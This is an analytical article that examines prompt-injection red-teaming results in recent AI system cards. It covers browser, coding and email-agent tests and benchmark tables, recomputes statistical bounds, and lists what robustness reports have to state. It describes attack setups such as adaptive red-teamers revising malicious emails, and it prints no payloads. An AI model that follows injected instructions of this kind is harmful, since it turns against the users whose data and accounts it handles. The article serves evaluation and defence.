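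The attacker also changes between cards. VentureBeat reported a success rate of 0% over 200 attempts for Opus 4.6 in coding, and Opus 4.5 had a rate of 10.0% within 200 attempts. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. The higher rate for Opus 5 is more likely due to better attacks than to a weaker model, since Gray Swan keeps training Shade to exploit models. Comparing a model with older models in the same table is therefore a better way to tell whether it has improved than comparing it with an older card.

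### Browser use: what the zero covers

Anthropic reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the browser test with auto mode on, which covered 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from this result. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23%. Counting each scenario as one trial gives a bound of 2.3% of scenarios. That is a very good result, but an attacker who could choose among a few hundred tasks might still find several that work.

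The results without safeguards show why an upper bound of 0.23% is too optimistic for the clean test. Opus 5 with thinking had a success rate of 3.70%, or about 48 successful attempts, all from 11 scenarios. On average, an attack that worked at least once worked more than four times out of ten. With clustering that strong, the upper bound would be roughly 1%.

(No whole number of successes in 1,290 attempts gives exactly 3.70%. The nearest, 48, gives 3.72%, so Anthropic probably rounded to 3.7% and then added a zero. Nothing depends on it here, but in other tables a mismatch like this can be the first sign of excluded runs.)

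This test is much better evidence for auto mode than the commissioned one, because its attacks did work with auto mode off. Auto mode reduced the number of broken scenarios from 11 to 0 for Opus 5 with thinking, from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5, and from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 with thinking.

Most of that evidence comes from the weaker models. With thinking on, Opus 5 followed the injection in just 11 scenarios, so only those tested the safeguards. Zero failures in 11 gives an upper bound of 24% on the share of such scenarios that auto mode would miss. Mythos 5's 71 scenarios give a bound of 4.1%. Both figures assume that the injections would have succeeded again in the same scenarios without auto mode.

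The test differs from ordinary use in two ways that the percentages don't show. First, Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack, which makes the test stricter than ordinary browsing. Second, the column without safeguards describes a configuration that nobody can buy, because Claude Cowork, the office-work agent in which Anthropic ran the models, always uses at least the probes. The other column describes the safest configuration. The table has no figure for Cowork with auto mode off, which leaves only the probes.

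Anthropic also doesn't say what changed between the ten attempts on a scenario. It calls the evaluation adaptive and attributes the attacks to professional red-teamers, but they could have repeated one payload, tried ten different ones or revised the payload after each failure. The 2.3% bound applies in each case, but to a different kind of attacker.

A result for one kind of task is weak evidence about another. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was compromised in 8 of 40 coding scenarios, no more than Opus 5. In the browser, it was compromised in 71 of 129 scenarios, while Opus 5 with thinking was compromised in 11.

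### The fixed benchmark

The Gray Swan benchmark lets readers compare developers because every model faces the same saved attacks. It builds on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and adds 28 new scenarios. Anthropic's chart shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if every scenario were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
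| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The gap between the last two columns is widest for Sol, so its weakness is probably concentrated in some of the scenarios. Its average success rate of 20.0% over 28 scenarios means the rates for the individual scenarios sum to 5.6. Each rate is at most 1, so attacks must have succeeded in at least six scenarios.

Opus 5's 2.0%, summed over 28 scenarios, equals only 0.56 of a scenario. Its two published figures would both result if attacks succeeded on 5.3% of attempts in one scenario and never succeeded in the other 27.

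The chart has no uncertainty intervals, and the card doesn't give the number of times each attack ran. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, Opus 5's 0.2% is about two successes, compared with about six for Opus 4.8. Two equally robust models would split those eight successes at least that unevenly 29% of the time. So the improvement, which looks large, may rest on four attacks. Sol's 3.1% would be about 35 successes, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 35 and two.

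Anthropic gives several caveats, not all of which favour Claude. One that does concerns safeguards. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public endpoints, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would make the rival models look better than they are, so Opus 5's lead could be larger than the chart shows.

Participants in Gray Swan's competition attacked several models, and the benchmark includes the attacks that worked well across models. Attacks that exploited a peculiarity of a single model would tend to be excluded, so the benchmark mostly measures weaknesses that models share. It also puts any model attacked in the competition at a disadvantage, because attacks that had already beaten that model were more likely to be chosen. For this reason, Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models.

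Benchmarks of this kind also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models scored at or near the maximum, which left little difference between their scores.

### A single robustness score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports, as its main internal result, that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, averaged over queries to the model, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks therefore succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra and 3.77% against Sol, an eighteenfold reduction.

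That supports the claim that Astra resists the average attempt by this attacker far better than Sol does, but not a claim about persistent attackers. If attempts are independent and succeed 0.21% of the time on average, the success rate could be anywhere from 0.21% to 3.1% within 15 attempts, and from 0.21% to 19% within 100. Readers also can't calculate a confidence interval, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of queries or scenarios. Two failures in 950 independent queries would give an interval of 0.03% to 0.76%, while 210 failures in 100,000 would give 0.18% to 0.24%.

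The indirect-injection score also depends on the attacker, GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its production models, so the score partly measures how well a model resists an attacker used in its training. The Astra card describes jailbreak tests with attackers that OpenAI kept out of training, but it describes no such tests for indirect injection.

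Results for the three GPT-5.6 models show how much this can matter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August figures, and Anthropic's card reports the same models' results on the Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | OpenAI's test, average success rate | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
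| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The three models rank in the opposite order on the two tests. Luna was the most robust against GPT-Red and the least robust against human-written attacks, so a buyer who relied on OpenAI's score would have chosen the model that did worst on the other test. Repeated attempts alone can't explain Luna's 43.9% rate, because an average success rate of 2.94% would produce at most 36% within 15 independent attempts. The Gray Swan attacks must have been stronger against Luna than GPT-Red's were.

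Older scores were even less informative. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Sol and Terra both scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's test of known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score at or near the maximum.

### The newest cards

OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra, and this result is closer in form to Anthropic's. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable to Opus 5's 2.0% because the tests used different attacks. OpenAI's figure comes from 1,810 attacks collected in two rounds of the Arena, and Anthropic's from 1,130 collected in one.

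Sol's rate is 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other, which shows the size of the problem. If the harder set raised every model's rate in the same proportion, Astra would score about 6.3% on Anthropic's set, roughly three times Opus 5's rate. The increase may differ between models, but Astra had its safeguards on and Opus 5 had none, so the comparison probably doesn't unfairly favor Opus 5.

The easiest numbers to check in OpenAI's card are in an appendix added on 29 September. It covers dots, agents powered by Astra that run continuously and act on new email without waiting for a request. In one test, each of 100 rollouts received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. In another, GPT-Red revised a single email after each failure, making 2,638 attempts across 100 separate chains. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks in either test.

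| Test of dots | Unit | Clean observations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many emails at once | Attack email | 16,600 | 0.018% |
| Many emails at once | Rollout | 100 | 3.0% |
| One email, revised | Attempt | 2,638 | 0.11% |
| One email, revised | Chain of about 26 attempts | 100 | 3.0% |

The rows for rollouts and chains are more reliable than the others, since results within a rollout or chain aren't independent. Even the 3.0% figure holds only if the 100 rollouts or chains are independent, which they may not be if they share a few tasks. OpenAI doesn't report running the same attacks against a weaker agent, so the result may be partly due to a weak attacker.

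Human testers did find attacks that worked. OpenAI says manual testing led it to change the rules on when dots must ask the user for confirmation. It also says it is still working on known vulnerabilities, and that exploiting them typically requires considerable preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques. Many of these attacks were hard to reproduce, and the card doesn't give the counts needed to estimate their success rates.

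For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later in September, OpenAI reports substantial improvements over their predecessors on the same internal tests.

Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 as Anthropic's newest Opus model on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model makes the weaker claim that its results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. It adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. On some of these tests, no model could have shown more than "similar or better". Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 computer-use scenarios and in none of 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, so a model that resisted every attack would improve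 on the first result by only one scenario and would match the second.

Earlier cards included a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the latest model for rewards. In July, Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5. Its results could be more informative than another thousand attempts by Shade, because the bounty would bring in attackers with different methods.

### What a report has to state

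The gaps in these cards are mostly small ones that a few more numbers would fill. A reader can recompute a claim of resistance if the report gives:

- the version of the model, the software around it, its settings and the safeguards that were on
- who or what wrote the attacks, which models the attacker practised on, and what the attacker saw after a failure
- how many scenarios there were, how the tester chose them, and whether the agent always reached the payload
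- how many attempts each scenario had, and whether the payload was repeated, redrawn or revised between them
- the number of successes in each scenario, for every configuration
- how the grader decided what counted as a success, how often it was wrong, and what happened to crashed or excluded runs
- the method behind any interval or bound, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided

The number of successes in each scenario is the item most often missing from published results and the easiest to add. For the coding test, these counts would fit in a 40-row table and settle every comparison that the published totals leave unresolved.

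For the browser result, a claim that a reader could check might be worded as follows:

> In July 2026, professional red-teamers attacked Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Cowork with auto mode on, in 129 browser scenarios. They made ten attempts at each scenario, and every attempt failed. Counting each scenario once, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios such attackers would break within ten attempts is 2.3%.
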